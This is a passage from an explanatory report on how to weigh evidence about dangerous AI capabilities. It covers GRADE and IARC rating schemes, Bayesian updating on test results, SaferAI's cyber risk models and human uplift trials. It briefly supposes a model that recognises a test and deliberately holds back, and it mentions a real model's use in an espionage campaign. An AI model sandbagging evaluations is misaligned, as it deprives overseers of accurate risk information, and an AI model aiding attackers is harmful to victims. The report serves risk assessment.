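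Much of the disagreement comes from treating a rating as a decision. A company that dismisses evidence of danger just because it is rated "very low certainty" is making the tobacco industry's mistake, or using its tactic. Using GRADE properly also means rating the company's own reassuring test by the same rules. If Model M's developer dismissed the intrusions as very low certainty, it would have to admit that its own test provides only low-certainty evidence. Whether low certainty is enough for a release depends on the stakes and on how easily the developer could reverse the decision, which GRADE leaves to the later step.

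### How the cancer agency combines evidence

GRADE works best when one kind of study can settle the question. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, rarely has such a study because it cannot expose people to a suspected carcinogen to see whether they develop cancer. Instead, it combines three kinds of evidence: studies of cancer in people, experiments on animals, and research on the mechanisms by which a substance might cause cancer in the body.

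A working group of experts first rates each kind separately. Human evidence is "sufficient" if the studies have established a cause and reasonably ruled out chance and bias. It is "limited" if a causal link is credible but those other explanations remain possible. The group then applies rules, which IARC (2019) sets out in the introduction to its reports:

| Category | Main ways in |
|---|---|
| Group 1, carcinogenic | Sufficient human evidence; or sufficient animal evidence plus strong evidence of mechanism in exposed people |
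| Group 2A, probably carcinogenic | Usually at least two of: limited human evidence, sufficient animal evidence, strong evidence of mechanism. At least one must involve exposed people or human cells or tissue |
| Group 2B, possibly carcinogenic | Usually one of the three |

The experts may depart from the rules in exceptional cases if they explain why. They can also discount animal tumours that arise in a way that does not happen in people.

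Ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals use to sterilise instruments, shows how this works. IARC rated the human evidence as limited in 1987, when it put the gas in Group 2A, and again in 1994. According to IARC's *Ethylene Oxide* (1994), the largest study of sterilisation workers found barely more deaths from cancers of the blood and lymph system than expected, although the risk rose with exposure. The study estimated that a working lifetime of low exposure would raise the rate to 1.2 times normal. GRADE reviewers would want at least a doubling before raising the rating for effect size.

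The rest of the evidence was much stronger. The gas caused several kinds of tumour in rats and mice. It reacts directly with DNA, and 11 of 14 studies found damaged chromosomes in the blood cells of exposed workers. The working group moved ethylene oxide to Group 1 because the animal experiments showed that the gas could cause cancer and the workers' blood showed that the same kind of damage was occurring in people. IARC's *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019) says that working groups had previously used mechanism to move a provisional classification up or down. The 2019 rules treat mechanism as a full third kind of evidence and make a route like this one explicit. Most substances in Group 1 are still there because studies of people were enough, according to The Cancer Atlas' *Risk Factors*.

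AI assessors could adapt the scheme by replacing the human studies with evidence from incidents and from trials with people, and the animal experiments with tests of models. Records of what a model did in a real attack, such as Anthropic's logs of Claude finding weaknesses and sorting stolen data, would serve as the evidence of mechanism. A model might then go into the top category if it had shown the ability in good tests and records showed real attackers using that ability, even if nobody could prove that the attacks would have failed without it.

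Model M would probably fall in the equivalent of Group 2B, "possibly dangerous", based on the two intrusions alone. It could move up under another IARC rule, which generally treats a substance as a probable carcinogen if strong evidence about its mechanism places it in the same class as a known or probable carcinogen. Benchmark scores similar to the rival's would not be strong enough evidence, because Epoch found that models with equal scores performed quite differently at real work. Evidence that Model M can complete the rival's steps in the two intrusions would come much closer.

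IARC's standard for reassurance is also much stricter than anything M's developer has met. A working group needs several high-quality studies that agree and cover the full range of human exposures to conclude that the evidence suggests a substance does not cause cancer in people. Even then, the conclusion applies only to the conditions studied, and IARC states that nobody can exclude a very small risk. A few poor or inconclusive studies count as "inadequate" evidence, which supports no conclusion either way. One pass, at one computing budget and with one set of tools, would also count as inadequate.

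The scheme has a serious limitation for release decisions. IARC classifies hazards, meaning whether something can cause cancer, and does not assess the size of the risk. Tobacco smoke and processed meat are both in Group 1, although smoking kills far more people. If AI assessors used the same categories, most capable models might soon be in the top one, and a developer would still not know how many attacks to expect from releasing M.

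IARC's safeguards against bias would also be hard to copy. Members of its working groups must have no conflicts of interest, and they may not take paid work on the topic until IARC publishes the final report. AI developers assess their own models, so a similar rule would prevent them from judging the risk themselves. The working groups also consider only studies that are public and detailed enough for others to judge their quality. That requirement might have excluded Anthropic's 2025 report on the espionage campaign, because the company withheld the technical traces that would have let outsiders check it.

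## How can the evidence be combined in numbers?

IARC's categories describe how strong the evidence for a hazard is, but a developer deciding whether to release Model M also needs to know how likely the danger is. The developer can estimate this with Bayes' rule, which turns a prior (the probability someone gives a claim before counting a new piece of evidence) into a posterior (the probability afterwards).

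### Updating on a test result

The rule is simplest in odds. A 30% chance that M has the dangerous ability means odds of 30 to 70, or 3 to 7. The rule then takes one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a test result is its probability if M is dangerous divided by its probability if M is harmless. Suppose M's cyberattack test passes 20% of dangerous models and 95% of harmless ones. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.20 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.21. Multiplying the prior odds of 3/7 by 0.21 gives odds of about 0.09 to 1, or a probability of about 8% that M is dangerous.

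Counting models gives the same answer. Of 100 models like M, 30 are dangerous and 70 are harmless. On average, 6 of the dangerous ones and 66.5 of the harmless ones pass. So about 8% of the models that pass (6 of 72.5) are dangerous.

A failed test would be much stronger evidence than a pass. Its likelihood ratio would be 0.80 ÷ 0.05, or 16, which would raise M from 30% to 87%. A pass divides the odds by only slightly less than five.

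The probability that M is dangerous after it passes the test once depends on both the prior and the test's miss rate. The table gives this probability, assuming the test passes 95% of harmless models.

| Prior | Test misses 5% of dangerous models | Test misses 20% | Test misses 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 2% | 7% |
| 30% | 2% | 8% | 21% |
| 60% | 7% | 24% | 49% |

If the prior probability of danger is 30%, passing the same test can leave a 2% or a 21% chance of danger, depending on the test's miss rate, which developers mostly have to judge indirectly. If M's developer thinks miss rates of 5% and 60% are equally plausible, it should use their average, 32.5%, which gives a 13% chance of danger. Whether any of these chances is low enough for a release depends on how bad it would be to release a dangerous model or hold back a safe one.

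A second pass helps only if the second test can catch what the first one missed. If M passes another test with the same error rates, and the two tests' errors are independent, the probability that M is dangerous falls from 8% to about 2%. But if both tests stop M after the same small computing budget, and the second therefore always repeats the first one's result, a second pass is certain after the first whether or not M is dangerous. Its likelihood ratio is then 1, and the probability stays at 8%.

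Most pairs of tests fall between these extremes. If four out of five dangerous models that pass the first test would also pass the second, passing the second lowers the probability of danger only to 7%. An independent test that misses 40% of dangerous models would lower it to about 4%. If a developer can afford only one more test, a weaker one that works differently may therefore be more useful than a good one that shares the first test's flaw.

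### Counting each piece of evidence once

The 30% prior can come from earlier updates. Suppose M's developer starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, because the trend puts the threshold some months away. It judges the two reported intrusions to be twice as likely if models at M's level help attackers as if they don't, which doubles the odds to 1 to 2. The trial of an older model found no uplift. The developer thinks such a trial would find no uplift 60% of the time if M has the ability and 70% of the time if it doesn't, so it multiplies the odds by 6/7, which gives 3 to 7, or 30%.

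The panel's worry adds nothing to this calculation if its members were only reacting to the two intrusions. If the developer treated that worry as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, the prior would rise to 46%. The developer would then estimate a 15% chance that M is dangerous after passing its test, instead of 8%.

The order of the updates doesn't matter, as long as each likelihood ratio takes account of the evidence already counted. This is hard when one event is evidence about two unknowns. The rival model in the intrusions scored about as low as M, so it would presumably have passed M's test. If investigators established that it gave the attackers serious help, they would have found a dangerous model that the test misses. The developer would then have reason to raise both its prior and its estimate of the miss rate. If it raised that estimate from 20% to 60%, then after a pass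 the probability that M is dangerous would be 21%, even with the prior unchanged.

Bayesian networks are designed to combine pieces of evidence that depend on one another. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows join related variables, and each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it. A network for M might have arrows from "M is dangerous" and "the test is weak" to "M passes", and another from "the test is weak" to "the rival passes". Evidence about the rival would then change how strong M's pass is as evidence of safety, without being counted twice.

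*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends such networks because they can combine different kinds of evidence and update as more arrives. Its worked example breaks phishing, the criminal use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money, into measurable variables instead of proposing one final threshold.

The networks quickly become large. A variable with three yes-or-no variables pointing to it needs probabilities for eight combinations, and one with ten needs them for 1,024. Somebody has to estimate each probability, usually with very little data.

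### Borrowing results from an earlier model

Developers often have more results for an earlier model than for the new one, M. Suppose the earlier model completed a hacking task in 30 of 100 attempts, and M has completed it in 2 of 20. The old results are some evidence about M, but they should probably count for less than M's own.

The calculation starts with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data. Including these, the estimate from M's own results alone is 3 successes in 22 attempts, or 14%.

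A power prior adds the old results at a reduced weight. Statisticians raise the probability of the old data to a power between 0 and 1, which for simple counts means multiplying the old successes and attempts by that weight, *w*:

estimated success rate = (1 + 30*w* + 2) ÷ (2 + 100*w* + 20)

| Weight on the old results | Old attempts counted | Estimated success rate for M |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14% |
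| One-fifth | 20 | 21% |
| Full | 100 | 27% |

Giving the old data full weight also produces too much confidence. If we ignore the old data, M's true rate has a 95% chance of lying between about 3% and 30%. At full weight, the range narrows to about 20% to 35%, which excludes the 10% that M achieved.

The mathematics does not determine the right weight. If a developer's limit were 20%, M would be under it at a weight of zero and over it at one-fifth, so a developer that chose the weight after seeing the results could choose whether M met the limit. It can avoid this by committing to a weight beforehand, based on how similar the two models are and how similar the two test procedures are. It should also investigate why the new model's score fell from 30% to 10%, since newer models are usually stronger. One possible explanation is that hacking material was removed from the training data.

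A robust mixture prior adjusts the weight on the old results according to how well they predict the new ones. The developer might start with a 50% chance that M closely resembles the earlier model, in which case the old results count in full, and a 50% chance that they are irrelevant. It then calculates how likely M's results are under each assumption. If M resembles the earlier model, the chance of exactly 2 successes in 20 attempts is about 3.4%. If the old results are irrelevant, every total from 0 to 20 is equally likely, so the chance is 1 in 21, or 4.8%. Bayes' rule then lowers the weight on the old results from 50% to 42%, and the estimate of M's success rate becomes 19%.

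The difference between the two methods is clearer with other results.

| M's result | Mixture prior: weight left on the old results | Mixture prior: estimate | Power prior at one-fifth weight: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 | 79% | 31% | 31% |
| 2 of 20 | 42% | 19% | 21% |
| 0 of 20 | 3% | 5% | 17% |

The methods agree when M matches the earlier model. When M fails every time, the mixture prior gives the old data almost no weight, but under the power prior the old data still raise the estimate to 17%.

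Discarding old data that conflict with new data is sensible in most fields, but it can be a mistake when testing for dangerous abilities. M might have failed all 20 attempts because the testers gave it poor tools or because it recognised the test and held back. The mixture prior would then discard the earlier model's alarming results just when the new test was misleading. A developer should use it only after ruling out those explanations, for example by running the earlier model again under the new test conditions. If the earlier model also fails, the test is at fault.

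### Pooling experts' estimates

Experts supply many of the numbers in these calculations, and they seldom agree. Suppose three specialists put the chance that M is dangerous at 1%, 10% and 40%. There are three simple ways to combine them:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 17% |
| Middle estimate (median) | 10% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 8% |

The third method multiplies the three experts' odds together and takes the cube root. A move from 1% to 2% counts as much as a move from 40% to 57%, because both roughly double the odds.

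If one of the three experts is right and nobody knows which, the plain average is the correct probability. It is also the right figure for expected damage, because the most worried expert may be the one who is right. A single extreme answer distorts the median less, but the median would still be 10% if the third expert had said 95%. Reporting only the median can therefore hide a serious warning, so developers should publish the individual estimates as well.

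Discussion can improve the estimates before anyone combines them. In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), experts first answer alone, then compare reasons, and finally answer again in private. For each quantity they give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence.

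The protocol doesn't always succeed. Murray and colleagues used it with nine cybersecurity specialists and checked whether the people furthest from the group's average also gave the widest ranges, as one might expect if they knew that well-informed colleagues disagreed. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one specialist to 0.8 for another, averaging 0.38, so some outliers were evidently quite sure of themselves. The check can't establish who was wrong, since the whole group could be.

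### SaferAI's method, step by step

Even an exact probability that M has the dangerous ability would not be a probability of harm. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts methods from nuclear power and aerospace to link the two. Murray and colleagues summarise its formula as the chance that a capability exists, multiplied by the chance that someone then misuses it and by the chance that the misuse causes harm. Testing M would not supply the last two figures, but if its developer put them at 50% and 40%, the 8% chance that M has the ability would become a 1.6% chance of harm.

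SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has built a more detailed chain for cyberattacks around the four-factor damage formula described earlier. The researchers, Murray and colleagues, break the work into six steps. The first two define a scenario and divide it into parameters.

Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. The starting categories allow 560 combinations, far too many to model. The nine scenarios kept were chosen to favour attacks that are common in the historical record, realistic for the attacker and likely to benefit from AI. In one of them, a criminal group of about ten people with roughly $1 million breaks into firms of 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a public website. The group copies a firm's data, encrypts the originals and demands about $100,000.

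The parameters are the four factors of the damage formula. The researchers divide the chance of success into stages taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. These include getting into the network, gaining administrator rights and moving from one machine to another. An attack fails if any required stage fails, so they multiply the chances of succeeding at each stage, given success at the one before. Small gains at each stage therefore compound. In a hypothetical five-stage attack, raising the chance of success at each stage from 60% to 70% raises the overall chance from 8% to 17%.

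The researchers next estimate the baseline, the damage to expect without useful AI, mostly from data that predate criminals' wide use of AI. A specialist then reviews every figure. To test whether reviewers were checking the figures, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, along with the written reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This result from one reviewer is mild evidence that the process works, but he could still have accepted honest mistakes that looked plausible.

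To link AI to the baseline, the researchers match each parameter to one of two benchmarks: Cybench, which consists of hacking puzzles, or BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that earned their finders rewards. Experts then translate benchmark scores into changes in the parameter. The team ranks the tasks by difficulty and asks the experts questions of this form: if this is the hardest task an AI can reliably solve, how likely is a criminal group with full access to that AI to complete this stage of the attack?

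Collecting estimates from experts is slow. The small-firm scenario has ten parameters, and the experts considered five levels of AI ability for each, so each expert made 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then revised them. According to SaferAI's plain-language account, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, the team used one language model to simulate five invented experts.

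The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. On each run it picks one expert, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Each expert is equally likely to be picked, so the results are an equal-weight pool of their views. Using one expert per run also preserves any relationships between that expert's answers. For example, an expert who expects AI to attract many new attackers may also expect those attackers to succeed more often.

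The simulation produces a range of possible values for the average yearly damage. The range describes the experts' uncertainty about that average, not how much the damage might vary from year to year.

### What the cyber results showed

The researchers ran the calculation for no AI, for the best AI of late 2025, and for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. They assumed that the late-2025 AI could solve 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. Models have advanced a great deal since, so those figures no longer describe the AI an attacker could use.

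Estimated damage was highest at the hypothetical level. Late-2025 AI had already raised it above the baseline in seven scenarios. Of these, amateur phishing showed the largest increase, because the simulated experts thought AI was already good at writing personalised messages and researching victims. Criminals attacking small firms also gained much more than those attacking large ones.

Estimated damage fell below the baseline in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large firms and espionage by a leading state. The simulated experts reasoned that existing AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the method also caused part of the fall. The baselines included a small chance of very large losses, and the simulated experts often gave narrower, more even ranges that left those losses out. Leaving them out lowers the average even when the typical loss stays the same,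 so these two results are poor evidence that AI made such attacks less harmful.

Human and simulated experts both estimated the small-firm scenario. The simulated experts' estimates of the chances of success were on average within 6% of the human ones, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70%. When these quantities were multiplied together, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total damage were in some cases more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. The results for the eight scenarios without human estimates may therefore be much too low, or the human experts may have overestimated the one scenario they judged.

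The human estimates were also very lopsided. Their mean lay above the middle half of the simulated results, so a minority of very high values strongly affected the expected damage. The spread widened as the AI became more capable, because the specialists had evidence about existing tools but had to imagine more capable ones. This matters for a developer such as M's, which always has to judge a model that nobody has used yet.

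Some of the more useful findings don't depend on exact totals. In the small-firm scenario, estimated damage was far more sensitive to scores on BountyBench than on Cybench, perhaps because BountyBench's tasks are harder and closer to real attacks. If that is right, a developer learns more about risk from one more BountyBench task than from several Cybench puzzles. For attackers without AI, gaining administrator rights was a bigger obstacle than moving between machines, but with late-2025 AI, moving between machines was the bigger obstacle. A firm that had focused its defences on administrator rights might want to shift some of them to blocking movement between machines.

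### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that the priors are invented. M's 30% rests on a starting figure of 20% and two likelihood ratios, and nobody measured any of them. But a developer that refuses to state a prior still uses one implicitly. Releasing M after it passes a test that misses 60% of dangerous models makes sense only if M was already unlikely to be dangerous, or if a 21% chance that it is dangerous is acceptable.

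Stating the prior lets other people substitute their own. Two assessors who start at 10% and 60% will still disagree after M passes, and if they accept the same likelihood ratio, the ratio between their odds will not change. If the test misses 5% of dangerous models, they end at 0.6% and 7%, and might agree about the release anyway. If it misses 60%, they end at 7% and 49%. The weaker the test, the more the decision depends on the prior, and the better the developer's reasons for that prior need to be.

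Some researchers hope that language models can supply priors where experts are scarce. In a 2026 workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues review studies in which models produced informative priors, but the models were biased towards well-documented subjects and gave answers inconsistent with one another. Using AI to estimate the risks of AI is also circular, because a reassuring estimate might come from a model capable enough to be dangerous.

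Dependence between factors is a more technical problem and can distort the estimate more. In the earlier invented example, each criminal group makes 20 attempts a year and causes $500,000 of damage per success. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, AI helps little, and 50 groups succeed 2% of the time. In the other, it helps a lot, and 200 groups succeed 6% of the time. An analyst who averages each factor separately gets 125 groups and a 4% success rate, which means 100 successes and $50 million of damage. But the two futures produce 20 and 240 successes, an average of 130, or $65 million of damage. Treating the factors as independent therefore understates the expected damage by almost a quarter.

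Murray and colleagues deal with part of this by tying the parameters to the same benchmark scores and drawing each run's values from one expert. They acknowledge that they don't measure how the number of attackers changes with the chance of success. Their networks also run only from scores to damage, so they can't be used to infer the AI's abilities from a reported break-in. Incidents influence the estimates only through the people who set the figures.

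Modelling every connection between parameters isn't practical. Jackson and colleagues point out that 5 parameters form 10 pairs that might be related, and that 10 parameters, the number in the small-firm scenario, form 45. Each added connection needs its own estimate, and the uncertainty in those estimates may do more harm than leaving the connections out. They advise keeping risk models small, though a small model can still include the most important shared causes.

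The results can also look more precise than they are. Several participants in the workshop doubted that extra detail was worthwhile with so little data, because it could give a false sense of accuracy. In some cases, plausible changes to the inputs change the conclusions. Wisakanto and colleagues respond by using broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, for both likelihood and severity. M's developer might report that the chance of danger after a pass is between 2% and 21%, and explain that the range is wide mainly because of uncertainty about the miss rate. This range is more useful to a regulator than a single figure of 8%.

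Analysts can use sensitivity analysis, which means varying each input to see how much the answer changes. An input that changes the answer a lot deserves more research, while an error in one that hardly changes it does little harm. Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several risk models with different assumptions, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do. Two models may disagree tenfold about yearly damage and still agree on which safeguard would prevent the most. Where they disagree, the analyst learns which assumption is responsible. Agreement is weaker evidence if both models use the same benchmarks or experts.

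A reader of *Quantitative AI risk assessment* questioned whether its long calculation, which multiplies separate estimates, helps at all. The reader suggested giving cybersecurity experts the AI model and a full description of what it can do, then asking them directly how much damage to expect. Experts could see a lot that benchmark scores leave out. The number of attacks might also rise sharply once one becomes profitable, and the calculation would miss that.

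Murray and colleagues concede in their methodology paper that experts who estimate a whole outcome can draw on knowledge that no list of stages includes, and that experts who estimate narrow stages may each be imagining a different attack. But separate stages let critics identify which number they dispute, while a direct estimate of $1 billion gives them much less to examine. A developer can do both, and a large gap between the two answers would be worth investigating.

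Causes that a risk model leaves out are harder to correct for. SaferAI's networks set the chance of success by an unlisted route to zero, for simplicity. They also assume that defences stay the same and that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, which raises the estimate, and they cover only familiar kinds of attack, which lowers it. Jackson and colleagues report a concern that many current risk models are in effect lower bounds, because they include only some of the ways harm could happen. A lower bound can help a company choose between safeguards or show that a model is too dangerous to release, but it can't show that a model is safe.

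Risk estimates can easily leave out rare disasters. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2025) separately models worms, which are programs that spread from computer to computer and damage data. In a pilot survey, cybersecurity specialists and successful forecasters estimated what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write the most advanced attack code. The median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected yearly damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. An analysis of ordinary ransomware would miss nearly all of this risk. The survey's figures assume that AI provides this help, so a developer still has to estimate how likely its model is to do so.

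SaferAI's calculation takes the benchmark scores as accurate, so it also leaves out weak elicitation, which affects every scenario at once. Murray and colleagues expect that if they added the chance that testers had failed to draw out a model's full ability, it would outweigh every other parameter. Likewise, increasing Model M's miss rate from 5% to 60% raises the probability of danger about tenfold.

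Defenders of these methods often cite nuclear power. When work began on the first large study of the probability of reactor accidents, one adviser asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Critics attacked the report when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published it in 1975, and the commission partly rejected it in 1979. But the report had found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the danger than the large failures that regulators worried about, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 began with minor faults. Because the engineers had written down their assumptions, they could also correct them one at a time.

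The comparison is a fair defence of imperfect first attempts but a less convincing forecast of how accurate AI risk models will become. Engineers can list a reactor's parts and measure how often each fails, whereas an AI system has no such list and its attackers adapt. Touzet and colleagues also found that the five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, never rely on probabilities alone. These industries add firm guarantees against the worst outcomes, which nobody can yet give for AI systems because their inner workings are so poorly understood.

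No one has yet checked SaferAI's estimates against real losses. Murray and colleagues note that AI and the record of attacks are changing at the same time, so it is difficult to attribute a rise in attacks to any one level of AI ability. Some of the effects they predict should still be large enough to notice. For example, they expect one type of criminal group would carry out many more ransomware attacks if AI mastered BountyBench, and security companies could look for that increase.

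Parts of a risk model are easier to check than the whole. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions before controlled trials in which people attempt hacking tasks with and without AI, then compare the predictions with the results. They expect such trials to be the least noisy check available. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing trial results with a risk model's estimates before adding the results to the model, since a trial can test a prediction only if its results weren't used to make that prediction.

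## Do trials with people confirm what test scores suggest?

Researchers have run controlled trials with people in biology, software and persuasion, which an assessor can compare with the earlier tests or short experiments. The more realistic trials mostly found much smaller effects, and a repeat of the software trial then suggested the opposite effect from the first.

### Beginners in a laboratory

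OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 279 questions and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Newer models do well on a similar test about work with human pathogens. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 48.3% to 61% for 13 models, compared with 31% for human experts.

These scores left open whether a chatbot would enable beginners to do laboratory work that normally takes years to learn, as one of the organisers of Active Site's trial explained in a post for METR (2026). An assessor who had only the scores would conclude that anyone with a chatbot has a better adviser than most specialists, and could easily go on to expect beginners to manage such work.

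*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial whose results forecasters had badly misjudged. The 153 beginners, mostly undergraduates, could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and the staff who judged their samples did not know which group had produced them.

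Only four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. An assessor who had only this result would see no benefit from AI and might conclude that the models of 2025 did not help beginners, especially because GRADE initially rates evidence from randomised trials as high certainty.

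Too few people finished the trial to rule out a benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. With only five finishers in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a statistically significant result. The researchers calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

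If AI doubled the odds, the trial would still have found no significant effect 64% of the time. If AI made no difference, it would have found no significant effect about 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.64 ÷ 0.95, or 0.67, so by Bayes' rule someone who thought a doubling and no effect equally likely should lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to 40%. For a tripling, the same calculation lowers it from 50% to 22%. These calculations use only the lack of a significant result. The AI group also did slightly worse, which makes a large benefit a little less likely still.

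The researchers then fit a Bayesian model that pooled all five of the trial's tasks, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They ran this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the one they had planned. Other results also fit a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. The AI group also did better at growing cells, and succeeded about six days sooner on average.

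A separate study suggests why people did not get the full benefit of the models' ability. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a trial in which beginners answered biology questions on a computer, with or without AI. The study had 57 participants, and its models included o3 and Claude Opus 4, which Active Site's participants also used, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a little more than threefold. The published figure is "4.16 times more accurate", but its interval, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio.

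| What beginners did | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% correct | 27.7% correct |
| Answered the test on human pathogens | 10.4% correct | 41.3% correct |
| Grew cells in the laboratory | 55.3% succeeded | 68.8% succeeded |
| Completed all three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% succeeded | 5.2% succeeded |

The first two rows and the last two come from different people, so the comparison is rough. Beginners with AI scored higher on the virology test than expert virologists, who averaged 22.1%, but lower than o3 alone (43.8%). Some of the AI's ability was probably lost when beginners had to ask the questions and choose among the answers. Much more was lost in going from written answers to laboratory work.

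Hong and colleagues offer some reasons. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because people learn manual skills better by watching. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. Models often made mistakes on the task that required analysing DNA sequences, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

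Test scores can also make a model look less useful than it is. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a test on finding mistakes in published laboratory protocols, in which every model scored below the 42% median of 19 scientists with doctorates. Scoring below experts doesn't make a model harmless, because a beginner can benefit from any adviser who knows more than they do. Models of that period did help Active Site's participants get further.

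### Developers on their own projects

How much AI speeds up programmers matters for safety because companies such as Anthropic treat AI that greatly accelerates AI research as a danger in itself. Early experiments suggested large gains. Developers who used AI finished set exercises 56% faster in one study and 21% faster in another. Models were also doing well on programming benchmarks. But the first study's exercise, writing a very basic web server, is not much like most programmers' work.

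*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a more realistic trial, run for METR. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on large, established projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, most of which took a couple of hours, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet through a popular code editor.

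The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Among outside specialists, 34 in economics predicted a 39% cut and 54 in machine learning predicted 38%. Tasks instead took 19% longer when AI was allowed. After finishing, the developers still believed AI had cut their time by 20%. On a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they thought they were taking 80 minutes when they were taking 119.

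Taken alone, the benchmarks and forecasts suggested that AI was already greatly speeding up software research, while the trial suggested that it was slowing experienced programmers down, and perhaps that any acceleration of AI research was far away. Becker and colleagues warned against reading the trial that way. They found evidence that the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, and the projects' size and complexity, had contributed to the slowdown. They also thought that more reliable models might soon produce a speed-up in the same setting.

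METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The results, published in February 2026, cover more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 (16 people) | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers (10 people) | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
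| New developers (47 people) | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The second trial doesn't establish a speed-up, because both of its confidence intervals include no change. METR thinks the real gain was probably larger than measured, since developers had begun to avoid working without AI. Some refused to take part, between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to take part.

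Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 10 hours by hand, and AI cuts seven of them to 9 hours and the other three to 2 hours. AI reduces the total from 100 hours to 69, a saving of 31%. If the developer keeps the three tasks that would be most painful without AI out of the trial, it will record a saving of only 10%.

The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The developer also expected the trial's result to be out of date within three months.

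Measuring time also became harder. Some developers set an AI agent to work and did something else while they waited, so they couldn't easily report how long a task had taken. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning each person to work either always or never with AI. The last option would stop people from choosing which tasks to submit, but would make recruiting people who rely on AI even harder. Assessors most need to know about these heavy users, because they probably resemble the staff of AI companies.

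Surveys are a cheaper alternative. METR (2026) also ran one on the effects of AI tools around March 2026, and considers surveys a flawed but useful complement to other evidence. The first trial is a good reason to be cautious about them, since experienced people were wrong about whether AI had made them faster at all. A staff survey like Anthropic's may show whether employees think a model can replace a colleague, but it is a poor measure of how much faster they work.

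### Open and covert persuasion

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when these experts could choose their subjects, do research, practise for hours and win £1,000 bonuses. Coaching did not close the gap. The experts matched the AI only when it had to write at human speed and length, which suggests its advantage comes from producing a lot of information quickly. The AI was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for a charity.

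The charity result matters because critics often say that experiments change only people's stated opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on political behaviour. An assessor who had only these experiments would have good reason to think that a hostile government or a dishonest company could use a chatbot to change a country's politics.

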